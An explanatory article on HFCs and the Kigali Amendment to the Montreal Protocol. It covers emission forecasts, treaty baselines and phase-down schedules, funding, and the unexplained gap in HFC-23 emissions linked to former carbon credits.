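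The recovery of the ozone layer also adds some warming, whichever substitutes people use. Friedel and colleagues cite an estimate that rising ozone will add 0.27 watts per square metre between 2015 and 2050, and that falling levels of CFCs and related gases will cause about half of this. Their own study covers only the past and does not establish how large the effect will be.

HFCs also have a small indirect effect on ozone. Hurwitz and colleagues (2015), in *Ozone Depletion by Hydrofluorocarbons*, found that HFCs warm the stratosphere, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. HFCs also strengthen the rise of ozone-poor air in the tropics. Assuming the HFC growth expected at the time, their model projected about 0.035% less ozone by 2050. This loss is far too small to cancel the benefit of removing chlorine.

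### The warming that CFCs would have caused

Without the Montreal Protocol, CFC use would probably have kept growing, so comparing the replacements only with past emissions doesn't show their full effect on the climate. *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders, Andersen and colleagues, 2007) estimated that emissions of ozone-depleting gases peaked in 1988 at the equivalent of 9.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement were 22 billion tonnes that year.

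The researchers assumed that without the treaty emissions would have grown by 2 to 3% a year, roughly in line with mature markets for refrigeration and foam. By 2010 they would have reached 15 to 18 billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent, compared with the 1.4 billion that the researchers expected under the treaty. From the difference they subtracted a fifth for the cooling from ozone loss and 0.9 billion tonnes for the HFCs in use by then:

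| Emissions in 2010 | Billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting gases avoided | 13.3 to 16.7 |
| Cooling from ozone loss | −2.7 to −3.3 |
| HFC emissions | −0.9 |
| Net reduction | 9.7 to 12.5 |

The net reduction was about five to six times the first-period target of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Newer work by Friedel and colleagues suggests that this estimate allowed too little for the cooling caused by ozone loss. If that cooling cancelled half of the avoided warming instead of a fifth, the net reduction would still be about 6 to 7 billion tonnes, several times the emissions of HFCs.

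These figures depend on what governments would have done without the Montreal Protocol. Velders and colleagues acknowledged that countries would almost certainly have included CFCs in the Kyoto Protocol instead, because CFCs warm the climate so strongly. But they expected that those cuts would have come later, when emissions were larger and harder to reduce. HFCs also compare less favorably with ammonia or hydrocarbons than with CFCs, though those alternatives were not always ready or safe when users had to switch.

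### Growth in cooling

In the 1990s and 2000s, families in developing countries bought refrigerators and air conditioners as soon as they could afford them. The share of urban Chinese households with a refrigerator rose from near zero in 1980 to 80% in 2000, and the share with a room air conditioner rose from near zero in 1992 to 30% in 2004. In India, appliance ownership grew by 11% a year between 1998 and 2002, while the economy grew by about 6%. Demand could also exceed one machine per home, as in Japan, which already had two air conditioners per household.

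Developing countries' combined use of CFCs and HCFCs grew by about 8% a year between 1998 and 2007, even as they cut CFCs. At that rate use doubles in nine years, so growth could cancel the climate benefit of switching to a gas with a somewhat lower global warming potential (GWP) within a decade or two. The usual replacements for HCFC-22 did not have a lower GWP.

In 2007 governments agreed to phase out HCFCs sooner and to promote replacements that did less harm to the climate, but did not require those replacements to have a low global warming potential (GWP). According to a 2009 paper by Velders and colleagues, the earlier phase-out avoided HCFC emissions equivalent to 12 to 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in total. They found that the extra HFCs would more than cancel this saving after 2020, leaving combined emissions of CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs up to 0.4 billion tonnes a year higher.

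### The 2009 forecast

Guus Velders, of the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, and his colleagues wanted to know how far HFC emissions would rise if governments did nothing more. They built their forecast in several steps:

1. They started from reported HCFC use in developing countries and extended its recent growth to 2012.
2. From 2013 they let demand grow with the economy, by 3.8 to 6.3% a year. Over 37 years this compounds to a four- to nearly tenfold increase, but they capped use per person at the level expected in the United States in 2020.
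3. They subtracted the HCFCs that the Protocol still allowed and filled the gap with HFCs and other alternatives, in the proportions seen in developed countries.
4. They added the gas to the bank in existing equipment and foams, and released a fixed share of the bank each year.

They forecast HFC-134a for cars separately, from the number of vehicles. For developed countries they used sales data and national projections.

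HFC emissions were projected to reach 5.5 to 8.8 billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent a year by 2050, mostly from developing countries. That would equal 9 to 19% of projected carbon dioxide emissions if governments took no climate action. If countries cut carbon dioxide emissions enough to hold its concentration at 450 parts per million, HFCs would equal 28 to 45% of the remaining carbon dioxide emissions. HFCs could therefore cancel much of the benefit of meeting a strict carbon dioxide target. The projected radiative forcing from HFCs in 2050 was 0.25 to 0.40 watts per square metre, more than three times what an earlier set of IPCC scenarios had implied.

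Even under this forecast, HFCs would not be worse for the climate than CFCs had been at their peak. Projected HFC use in 2050 was 2.3 to 3.5 times the 1989 peak for CFCs and HCFCs combined by weight, but HFCs have much lower GWPs than the main CFCs. The forecast's upper end was 8.8 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, slightly below the 9.4 billion that ozone-depleting gases had reached in 1988.

The forecast was higher than earlier ones partly because it was based on the expectation that developing countries would choose R-410A and R-404A. Older scenarios were based on HFC-134a in most uses. Air measurements supported the change. Emissions of HFC-125, which is in both blends, and of HFC-143a, the largest part of R-404A, were each more than twice as high in 2007 as projected in the older scenarios.

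DuPont's Mack McFarland, whose modelling had helped to change the company's position in 1986, co-wrote the paper, and DuPont supplied the analysis of which gases had replaced HCFCs. The company was also developing successors to HFC-134a, so it could gain from limits on HFCs. But the growth in the use of cooling and the air measurements did not depend on DuPont. The larger uncertainty was whether developing countries would copy the choices of richer ones. The forecast also assumed constant leakage rates and left out HFC-23.

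The researchers tested several ways to limit the growth. A worldwide ban on high-GWP gases in car air conditioners would reduce forcing in 2050 by only about 0.02 watts per square metre. Freezing HFC use in 2014 in developed countries and 2024 in developing countries, then cutting it by 4% a year, would reduce forcing in 2050 by 0.18 to 0.30 watts per square metre, and forcing would peak around 2040. Velders and colleagues noted that limits on consumption would be easier to enforce than limits on leaks, because a few companies made HFCs but hundreds of millions of machines contained them.

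### HFC emissions today

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, by Forster, Walsh and colleagues, estimates that emissions of HFCs and three smaller groups of fluorinated gases were equivalent to 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, plus or minus 0.5 billion. That was about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The estimate is based mainly on production and use data, not air samples, and is somewhat too high for HFCs alone because it includes the smaller groups.

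Ozone-depleting gases still added 1.4 billion tonnes in 2024. Velders and colleagues had expected emissions to fall to that level by 2010 and keep declining, but Forster and colleagues found that the decline had stalled over the past decade. Part of the difference arises because the recent estimate uses newer, higher GWPs. Annual HFC emissions have now roughly reached those of the gases they replaced, which the 2009 forecast projected would happen around 2020.

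The replacements still cause less warming than CFCs, because CFCs last so long in the air. HFCs contributed about 0.04 watts per square metre of forcing in 2019, according to IPCC figures cited by Friedel and colleagues, and had warmed the planet by about 0.02 °C. Friedel and colleagues estimate that CFCs and related gases contributed about five times as much forcing, even after counting the cooling from ozone loss.

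## How does the Kigali Amendment work?

The Kigali Amendment adds HFCs to the Montreal Protocol and sets falling limits on how much of them each country may produce and consume. The limits are measured in CO₂-equivalent, so a country can choose which gases to cut and in which industries. They took effect in 2019 for developed countries and in 2024 for most developing countries. By 2047, every country that has joined must be 80 or 85% below its baseline, but developing countries' baselines are high enough to let their HFC use grow first.

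### Why an ozone treaty covers HFCs

In 2009 two island states, the Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius, proposed bringing HFCs under the Protocol. The United States, Canada and Mexico submitted their own proposal the next year. Governments then argued for several years over whether to even form a group to discuss the idea, according to the *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. Forecasts of rapid HFC growth made the matter more urgent but did not settle which treaty should cover it.

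Opponents argued that the Montreal Protocol exists to protect the ozone layer, which HFCs do not deplete. They thought the gases should be regulated under the UN climate convention, whose Kyoto Protocol already covered them. On the last night of the talks, Russia still maintained that HFCs fell outside the Montreal Protocol's mandate.

Supporters found a legal basis in the Vienna Convention, the 1985 treaty from which the Protocol grew. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing for the tenth anniversary, the Convention's duty to protect people and the environment covers changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. That reading is strained because HFCs' own effect on ozone is tiny, but governments may widen a treaty by amending it.

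Countries had practical reasons to control HFCs through the Montreal Protocol. HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016, partly because the Protocol was phasing out CFCs and HCFCs. The Protocol limits production and trade, which governments can check more easily than the emissions covered by the climate convention. The Protocol also had a fund and a reporting system, and substitutes already existed for many uses of HFCs.

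The Amendment also leaves HFCs in the climate treaties, so a country that joins it keeps its obligations under those treaties. The United States wanted the preamble to mention the climate effects of the move away from ozone-depleting substances, but withdrew the wording after other delegations questioned it.

### The deal in Kigali

In November 2015, at a meeting in Dubai, the Protocol's members agreed to work towards an HFC amendment the following year. By July 2016 they had four rival proposals. The Protocol's technical panel estimated what each would achieve in developing countries by 2050, and what it would cost the Multilateral Fund:

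| Proposal | Emissions avoided (billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent) | Cost to the Fund (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 75.9 | 3.4 to 5.3 |
| Island states | 74.9 | 4.6 to 7.0 |
| European Union | 53.3 | 5.6 to 8.5 |
| India | 26.1 | 9.3 to 14.2 |

India's proposal was estimated to cost about eight times as much per tonne as the North American one. A later start gives companies time to build more factories around HFCs, which the Fund then has to help convert. These rough estimates left out HFC-23 and some of the Fund's other costs, and the panel warned that HFC use was hard to forecast. Still, the United States could use them to argue that early cuts would be cheaper and better for the climate.

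In September, shortly before the final meeting, leaders from more than 100 countries announced a coalition for an ambitious amendment, and donors promised US$80 million to implement it and improve energy efficiency (IISD, 2016).

Developing countries came to Kigali divided over dates. In July they had discussed splitting into six groups. African countries, island states and several Latin American countries wanted to start early. Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia preferred to freeze HFC use in 2025, in Thailand's case because it feared that its industry would not be ready in 2024. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states wanted more time. China defended letting countries choose between two baselines because their circumstances were very different. Canada complained that it could not judge the climate benefit without knowing which baseline each country would choose.

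On Thursday night the main negotiating group adjourned without discussing several critical issues, and many delegates lost hope. But more than 40 ministers were present, so negotiators could not stall by saying they had to consult their capitals. Ministers and delegates put the final package together in private meetings on Friday. It divided developing and developed countries into two groups each, the first time the Protocol had subdivided either category.

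Finally, Russia and four of its neighbours demanded that contributions to the Fund for HFC work be voluntary. The EU refused, because many countries had agreed to limits only on condition that richer ones would pay. Russia dropped the demand in return for having its objections recorded in the meeting report, and the members adopted the Amendment early on Saturday 15 October 2016.

### Limits and baselines

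The treaty text (Ozone Secretariat, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*) lists 18 HFCs but not HFOs, which Australia and others regarded as alternatives to HFCs rather than part of the problem.

A country that has to cut a million tonnes of CO₂-equivalent can give up about 255 tonnes of R-404A, the supermarket refrigerant, or about 1,480 tonnes of HFC-32. It can also use the same amount of refrigerant but switch to a gas with a lower CO₂-equivalent. For example, replacing R-410A with HFC-32 in new air conditioners cuts the CO₂-equivalent by 68% per kilogram. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*, which members adopted with the Amendment, leaves the choice of gases, industries and technologies to each developing country.

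Each country's baseline is its average HFC consumption over three years plus a share of its HCFC baseline, both in CO₂-equivalent. The HCFC share allows for users who were still changing from HCFCs to HFCs. Production limits follow the same pattern.

| Group | Baseline | Limit, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | HFCs in 2011–2013 + 15% of HCFC baseline | 90% from 2019, 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034, 15% from 2036 |
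| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | HFCs in 2011–2013 + 25% of HCFC baseline | 95% from 2020, 65% from 2025, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034, 15% from 2036 |
| Article 5 parties, group 1 (most developing countries) | HFCs in 2020–2022 + 65% of HCFC baseline | 100% from 2024, 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040, 20% from 2045 |
| Article 5 parties, group 2 (Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates) | HFCs in 2024–2026 + 65% of HCFC baseline | 100% from 2028, 90% from 2032, 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042, 15% from 2047 |

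Group 2 has more time than group 1 but a stricter final limit. Most of its reduction comes in 2047, when its limit drops from 70% of the baseline to 15%. Group 2 may also get a two-year delay to its 2028 freeze if a technology review finds that growth in some industries has passed a threshold.

### What the early headroom allows

Suppose a country in group 1 consumed HFCs equivalent to an average of 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2020–2022, and its HCFC baseline is 8 million. Its HFC baseline, in millions of tonnes, is

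10 + 0.65 × 8 = 15.2

| Period | Share of baseline | Cap (million tonnes of CO₂-equivalent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 100% | 15.2 |
| 2029–2034 | 90% | 13.68 |
| 2035–2039 | 70% | 10.64 |
| 2040–2044 | 50% | 7.6 |
| From 2045 | 20% | 3.04 |

The country can raise its HFC use by half before it reaches the first cap. Even the 2035 cap is slightly above what it used in 2020–2022, so it does not have to go below that level until 2040. But if its HFC use grew by 10% a year, it would pass the first cap of 15.2 million tonnes around 2025. At 6% a year, it would do so around 2028.

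Developing countries needed some of this room because they were still phasing out HCFCs. From 2020 to 2024 the Protocol let them use up to 65% of their HCFC baseline, the same share that the Amendment adds to their HFC baseline. In the example that is 5.2 million tonnes, nearly all of which the country has to give up by 2030. If it were all HCFC-22 and the country replaced it with the same weight of R-410A, the 5.2 million would become 6.0 million. Total HFC use would then reach 16.0 million even without growth, well above the 2029 cap. With HFC-32 as the replacement, the total would be 11.9 million. The headroom is therefore large enough only if the country chooses gases with a lower GWP than those richer countries chose earlier.

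Negotiators also had doubts about the alternatives. UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016) records experts telling delegates that many were so new that their prices had not settled. Large foam makers were already using cyclopentane, but it is flammable and did not suit the small companies that made up most of the industry in developing countries. HFOs were still too expensive for these companies.

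The headroom lets the example country keep adding equipment that will still need refrigerant when the cap is lower. An air conditioner sold in 2030 may need refrigerant until 2045, when the country's cap falls to a fifth of its baseline. Governments also chose baseline years that were still in the future, so a country could raise its baseline by using more HFCs in those years. Every 3 million tonnes of extra consumption during the three baseline years raises the annual baseline by 1 million tonnes. Imports count as consumption even if companies only store the gas, so stockpiling would have the same effect. Earlier baseline years would have removed this incentive, but would have given the smallest allowances to countries where few people yet had air conditioning.

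### The exemption for very hot countries

On very hot days, an air conditioner's refrigerant has to condense at a higher temperature. This raises the pressure in the machine, makes the compressor work harder and reduces the cooling capacity. Some substitutes that perform well in mild climates may therefore not suit hot ones.

The exemption is open to 34 listed countries where, over ten years, the monthly average of daily high temperatures was above 35 °C for an average of at least two months a year. The list does not match group 2. India is in group 2 but not on the list, while Egypt and Nigeria are on the list but in group 1.

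Only three kinds of equipment qualify for the exemption: ducted split systems, ducted packaged commercial units, and multi-split systems, in which one outdoor unit serves several rooms. The exemption does not cover the ordinary wall unit that cools a single room. A country must notify the Ozone Secretariat a year before its freeze begins, and the exemption lasts four years unless members extend it. The technical panel reviews whether suitable alternatives have become available. HFCs that a country uses under the exemption do not qualify for money from the Multilateral Fund, so the country has a reason not to claim more than it needs.

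The same decision gives these countries some protection if they exceed their HCFC limits in 2025 and 2026 because of HCFC-22 for the listed equipment. They have to request the delay and keep to the schedule in other industries. Members were also willing to be flexible about HCFCs in industrial process refrigeration if that would let a factory later switch straight to a low-GWP gas. In these cases they accepted slightly more damage to the ozone layer to avoid converting to high-GWP HFCs and then converting again.

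### By-product HFC-23, licences and trade

Limits on consumption do little about HFC-23, because most of it is a by-product. Without controls, a factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 typically also makes 150 to 400 tonnes of HFC-23. That is equivalent to 2.2 to 5.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or up to two-fifths of the example country's HFC baseline.

Since 2020 each member that makes HCFCs or HFCs has had to ensure that its plants destroy their HFC-23 emissions "to the extent practicable", using methods that the members have approved. It must also report emissions for each plant. The duty also covers plants that produce HCFC-22 as feedstock, which the HCFC phase-out does not limit. But the text does not define "practicable", which makes the duty easier to accept but harder to enforce. A draft would have capped emissions at 0.1% of a production line's output, but Belarus doubted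 that anyone could measure them that precisely. Switzerland proposed a stricter rule of zero emissions from process vents, which Saudi Arabia said would be costly.

Each country also has to license imports and exports of HFCs, whether the gas is new, used, recycled or reclaimed. A government needs to know how much crosses its border to calculate its consumption. Licences also help customs officers recognise smuggled gas. Countries had to set up the system by 2019, or within three months of the Amendment taking effect for them if they joined later, though developing countries could wait until 2021.

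From 1 January 2033, parties to the Amendment must stop trading HFCs with countries outside it. Under the Protocol's trade rules, this includes a country that belongs to the Protocol but has not accepted the HFC limits, unless the parties find that it is complying anyway. The ban discourages countries from staying out to produce HFCs for export. It also puts pressure on countries that make no HFCs, because they would lose most of their suppliers by staying out. The ban starts five years after group 2's freeze. It needed 70 parties to take effect, and the Amendment had 175 by early October 2026.

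### Who pays

The Multilateral Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of meeting the limits in developing countries, meaning the extra costs of changing over compared with carrying on as before. For example, a factory that changes from R-410A to propane may need gas detectors, ventilation and new charging equipment. The Fund can pay for those and, for a limited time only, for some of the higher running costs. It can also cover patents and royalties, training for repair technicians and customs officers, and the destruction of HFC-23. HFC producers that close a plant can receive compensation for lost profits and for their workers.

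Richer members promised "sufficient additional financial resources" but named no total in the decision. The Fund does not pay to convert capacity that companies added after 1 January 2020 in group 1 countries, or after 1 January 2024 in group 2 countries. Without a cut-off, a company could build an HFC factory and expect the Fund to pay for replacing it.

Many companies had already switched from CFCs or HCFCs to HFCs, some with the Fund's help, and they can receive money for a second conversion on the same terms as companies that have never had support. A company that moves to a lower-GWP HFC because nothing better is available can also receive money to convert again later, if its country needs that conversion to meet its final limit. These rules make it less risky for companies to switch before an ideal alternative exists, but the Fund may pay twice to convert the same factory.

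### Why HFCs have a phase-down

The Amendment lets countries keep using HFCs at 15 to 20% of their baseline indefinitely because some uses had no good replacement. In 2016 the technical panel found that eliminating HFCs from asthma inhalers was not yet technically or economically feasible. Dry-powder inhalers were an alternative for some patients, but the multi-dose type cost more than an HFC inhaler. In October 2026 the Ozone Secretariat reported that new inhaler propellants still had to pass strict safety tests and that some fire-suppression systems, including those in aircraft, had no fully viable substitute.

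The amount of gas a country can use under the remaining allowance depends on the gas's GWP. The example country's final cap of 3.04 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent would permit about 775 tonnes of R-404A a year or about 4,500 tonnes of HFC-32. A country could therefore keep using a moderate-GWP refrigerant in many machines, or reserve a higher-GWP gas for a few uses that depend on it.

Members can tighten the schedules later by adjustment. They asked the technical panel to review the alternatives in 2022 and every five years after that. Mostafa Tolba, who helped to negotiate the original Protocol, called this approach "start and strengthen", according to Durwood Zaelke and Zerin Osho, of an institute that campaigned for the Amendment (The Indian Express, 2026). The CFC limits began as a 50% cut and became a full phase-out within three years, so members might tighten the final HFC limits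 too, though the Amendment doesn't oblige them to.

### Energy efficiency without a binding duty

Manufacturers often have to redesign a machine when they change its refrigerant. Zaelke and Osho argue that this is the best time to make it more efficient, because the savings then last for the machine's whole life. A poor redesign can instead make the machine less efficient. The electricity used by the home air conditioner in the earlier example causes 7.5 tonnes of emissions over 15 years. If its one-kilogram charge escapes once, changing from R-410A to HFC-32 saves 1.4 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent, but using 19% more electricity would cancel that saving.

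At the Kigali meeting, Rwanda's environment minister, Vincent Biruta, said that strong action on efficiency could double the Amendment's climate benefit, from about half a degree of avoided warming to more than a degree. The 2022 ozone assessment, quoted in the fluorocarbon industry's *Kigali Amendment* summary, also found that efficiency could cut emissions by about as much as the HFC limits. But according to the assessment, the result depends heavily on how quickly power stations stop burning fossil fuels.

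Rwanda and Morocco proposed a separate decision on efficiency, which members approved as part of the package after little discussion. An early version would have set up a task force, but the final one asked the technical panel to review the options and invited countries to send information. Members also told the Fund's managers to prepare guidance on the cost of maintaining or improving efficiency when companies change refrigerants. The Amendment doesn't require any country to meet an efficiency target. Its limits apply to kilograms of gas, measured at factories and ports. A binding efficiency requirement would have needed performance standards for many kinds of machine and a way to check them in every country.

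## Is the HFC phase-down working?

World production and consumption of HFCs fell in 2024, but emissions of fluorinated gases were still rising in 2025, because machines keep leaking for years after they are sold. The usual estimate of the Kigali Amendment's benefit, 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming avoided by 2100, includes reductions that national rules would probably have achieved anyway. Emissions of one gas, HFC-23, are many times larger than countries report, and nobody has explained the difference.

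### Ratification and compliance

By mid-November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the Amendment, according to the news site allAfrica, up from 169 a year earlier. The 22 that had not ratified it included Iran, Iraq and Qatar, whose group does not face a freeze until 2028, as well as Algeria, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan.

Most countries with HFC limits are keeping to them. The Ozone Secretariat reported in October 2026 that almost all had met their first targets. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found more exceptions. Of the 122 countries with recent data, 14 had HFC consumption above their baseline (EIA 2025). Some of those figures were for 2023, before most developing countries had any limit, so not all 14 countries were in breach. But the baselines leave developing countries room to increase their HFC use, so a country already above its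 baseline will probably struggle with the later cuts.

Governments report their own figures, and most do so on time. By 31 October 2025, 194 of the 198 members had submitted their data for 2024, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). Members can restrict trade with a country that stays in breach. They first did this in November 2025, when they suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with other members.

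### Why emissions rise while sales fall

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and began to fall in developing countries that same year. The Kigali Amendment's limits probably explain part of the fall in 2024, when the cap for developed countries dropped from 90% to 60% of their baseline and the freeze began for most developing countries.

Stockpiling in the baseline years may explain another part. Companies in developing countries that bought extra gas in 2020–2022 could later use up their stocks and buy less, even if their customers needed as much as before. Data for several more years would show whether use itself is falling.

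UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, however, found that emissions of fluorinated gases rose again in 2025, according to the Mail & Guardian. HFCs make up most of that group, which also includes a few gases that the Amendment does not cover, such as sulphur hexafluoride.

Sales and emissions can move in opposite directions because of the bank of gas in existing equipment and foams. Each year

change in bank = new gas added − gas leaked

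gas leaked = leak rate × bank

The bank, and the leaks from it, keep growing as long as users add more gas than escapes. Suppose a country has 1,000 tonnes of HFCs in its equipment, of which 10% leaks each year, and its users buy 150 tonnes a year. If purchases then fall by 5% every year, emissions still rise for six years, from 100 tonnes to 114, by which time purchases are 26% lower. Emissions don't return to 100 tonnes until about year 14, when purchases have halved.

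HCFC-22 shows how long the delay can last. TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), a report by the Protocol's technical panel, put world emissions of the gas at about 300,000 tonnes in 2024. The panel attributed about 35,000 tonnes to feedstock use and the remaining 265,000 to the bank. Emissions from the bank alone were therefore higher than the world's total HCFC-22 emissions in 1990, although developed countries had ended almost all their HCFC consumption by 2020. At the Protocol's GWP, emissions from the bank equal about 480 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

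Rising emissions in 2025 therefore show that limits on new gas act slowly, not that the HFC limits have failed. Countries could cut emissions sooner by repairing leaks and recovering gas from scrapped machines, but the Amendment does not require either. The Multilateral Fund is paying for 127 developing countries to find out how much old gas they hold and plan its collection. The technical panel is due to estimate the world total in 2027.

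### How much warming does the Amendment avoid?

The Amendment is projected to avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. According to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026), this figure is the difference between projected temperatures with and without the HFC controls. The estimate therefore depends on how much HFC the world would have used without the Amendment.

The range of 0.3 to 0.5 °C comes from forecasts made before 2016, when few countries restricted HFCs. WMO's 2018 ozone assessment gave it as the warming that HFCs would cause by 2100 without controls, and projected that the Kigali Amendment would reduce this warming to less than 0.1 °C. The 2022 assessment used the same range for the warming avoided.

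The Ozone Secretariat uses a similar starting point. It forecasts that without the Amendment, annual HFC emissions would grow from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. It expects the Amendment to prevent more than 80 billion tonnes by 2050, avoiding about 0.1 °C of warming by then and up to 0.5 °C by 2100. The 80 billion probably comes from a different, higher forecast. If annual emissions rose in a straight line from 1.45 to 4.26 billion tonnes, they would total about 86 billion over the 30 years. Preventing 80 billion would leave only 6 billion, about four years of emissions at the 2020 rate, and the Amendment's schedule allows far more than that.

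In *Projections of hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) emissions and the resulting global warming* (2022), Guus Velders and his colleagues, who made the 2009 forecast, separated the Amendment's effect from that of other rules. They first compared their earlier projections with air samples, which showed that HFC emissions in 2017–2019 were about 20% lower than projected, mainly because industrial and commercial refrigeration used less HFC-143a, the largest ingredient of R-404A. The Amendment's limits had barely begun, so they could not have caused this difference directly, though some companies may have switched early because they expected limits.

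The researchers then projected emissions for three cases:

| Case | HFC emissions in 2050 (billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent) | Warming from HFCs by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 4.0 to 5.3 | 0.28 to 0.44 °C |
| National rules and recent trends, without the Amendment | 1.9 to 3.6 | 0.14 to 0.31 °C |
| National rules, recent trends and the Amendment | 0.9 to 1.0 | about 0.04 °C |

National rules and the Amendment together avoid 0.24 to 0.40 °C of warming compared with no controls. The Amendment avoids 0.10 to 0.27 °C compared with a baseline that already includes national rules and recent trends. The Secretariat's figure of 4.26 billion tonnes for 2050 is within the range for no controls and well above the range for national rules, so the Secretariat is counting the effect of those rules as a benefit of the Amendment.

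The lower figure may understate the Amendment's effect. Governments had been negotiating over HFCs since 2009, and some may have passed national laws because they expected a treaty. A government can also weaken its own law, as the United States has begun to do, and the treaty makes that harder for countries that want to stay in compliance. The effect of the Amendment alone is probably above 0.10 to 0.27 °C but below 0.3 to 0.5 °C.

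All these projections leave out HFC-23.

### HFC-23 and the carbon credits

Factories make HCFC-22 by reacting chloroform with hydrogen fluoride. Some of the product reacts once more and becomes HFC-23:

CHCl₃ + 2HF → CHClF₂ + 2HCl

CHClF₂ + HF → CHF₃ + HCl

A well-run plant produces less HFC-23 but cannot avoid making some. Burning the gas at high temperature destroys it, which is cheap for the amount of warming avoided. But there is little demand for HFC-23, so a plant that is neither required nor paid to destroy it saves money by venting it.

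In the 2000s, the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism gave projects in developing countries one credit for each tonne of CO₂-equivalent they avoided. Governments and companies in richer countries bought the credits to meet their own targets. The scheme assigned HFC-23 a GWP of 11,700, so a plant that made 3 kg of HFC-23 with every 100 kg of HCFC-22 could earn about 35 credits by destroying the HFC-23. At €10 a credit, that came to €3.50 for each kilogram of HCFC-22, on top of what the plant earned from selling it.

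Michael Wara, in *Is the global carbon market working?* (2007), calculated that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. He estimated that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion by 2012 for reductions that would cost less than €100 million if governments paid for the equipment directly. The credits also rewarded plants for making more HCFC-22 and for running in a way that produced more HFC-23. The scheme's managers tried to prevent this by admitting only existing plants and capping the HFC-23 eligible for credits at 3% of HCFC-22 production.

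These safeguards did not remove the incentive. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), Lambert Schneider examined the projects' monitoring data and found that some plants produced less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits, and more when they could. So some of the gas they were paid to destroy would not have existed without the payments. The European Union, the main market for the credits, stopped accepting them in 2013.

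Countries report that they are meeting the Amendment's duty to destroy HFC-23. TEAP added up their figures for 2024 and found that plants had produced about 23,800 tonnes as a by-product and released 1,003 tonnes of it, or about 4%. China accounted for 938 tonnes of the emissions, from 23 facilities, and India reported none. Total reported emissions were similar in 2023, at 959 tonnes. Figures for 2019–2022 are incomplete because some countries did not have to report until they had ratified the Amendment.

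Measurements of the air give a much higher figure. HFC-23 lasts so long that nearly all the gas released in one year is still in the air the next, so scientists can work out global emissions from the rise in its concentration. Emissions estimated this way peaked at about 17,000 tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019 and were about 14,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024.

| HFC-23 emissions | Tonnes a year |
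|---|---|
| By-product emissions that countries reported for 2024 | 1,003 |
| Other known sources, as TEAP estimates them | 500 to 2,500 |
| Total from known sources | 1,500 to 3,500 |
| Emissions calculated from air measurements | 13,000 to 15,000 |

The difference is around 10,000 tonnes a year, equivalent to about 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If it all came from the reporting plants, nearly half of their reported HFC-23 production would be escaping.

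The panel looked for other explanations:

- Factories that turn HCFC-22 into fluoropolymers, such as the coating on non-stick pans, may create 100 to 1,000 tonnes.
- Hydrochloric acid from HCFC-22 plants contains traces of HFC-23 and could release about 700 tonnes if nobody removed the gas first.
- Chip makers use HFC-23 to etch silicon, and their equipment gave off an estimated 490 tonnes in 2021 before any treatment.
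- HFCs and HFOs can form HFC-23 as they break down in the air, but probably less than 200 tonnes a year.
- HFC-23 as an impurity in leaking HCFC-22 adds only about 27 tonnes.

Even together, these sources are far too small to explain the higher emissions. The panel also found no new industry or process since 2015 that could explain them. It concluded that the difference "cannot currently be explained" and questioned whether countries' reports include every source.

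Some of the missing gas comes from China, the largest producer of HCFC-22. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, a 2024 paper in *Communications Earth & Environment*, found that emissions from eastern China were substantially higher than the country had reported for 2020–2022. EIA says China may account for up to half of the world's unexplained emissions between 2015 and 2022, according to Cooling Post. Locating the remaining sources requires monitoring stations downwind of the factories, and many regions have none.

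The end of the carbon credits may be one reason for the gap between reported and measured HFC-23 emissions. Once the payments stopped, a plant that had been paid to destroy HFC-23 had to cover the cost itself. In November 2025 the panel told governments that reported and measured emissions had diverged since 2015, when, it said, the market for the credits ended, but that any link was speculative. Nobody has published plant-level evidence that would show whether the two are linked.

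At the same meeting, one delegation wanted the panel to look specifically at eastern China, but others objected and the final decision named no region. A year later in Kigali, members asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily. They did not agree on how to set up new monitoring stations, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### The dispute over funding

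At the Kigali meeting in November 2026, members also agreed on US$695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier contributions. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports a record $965 million for 2024–2026, so the new total is 28% lower.

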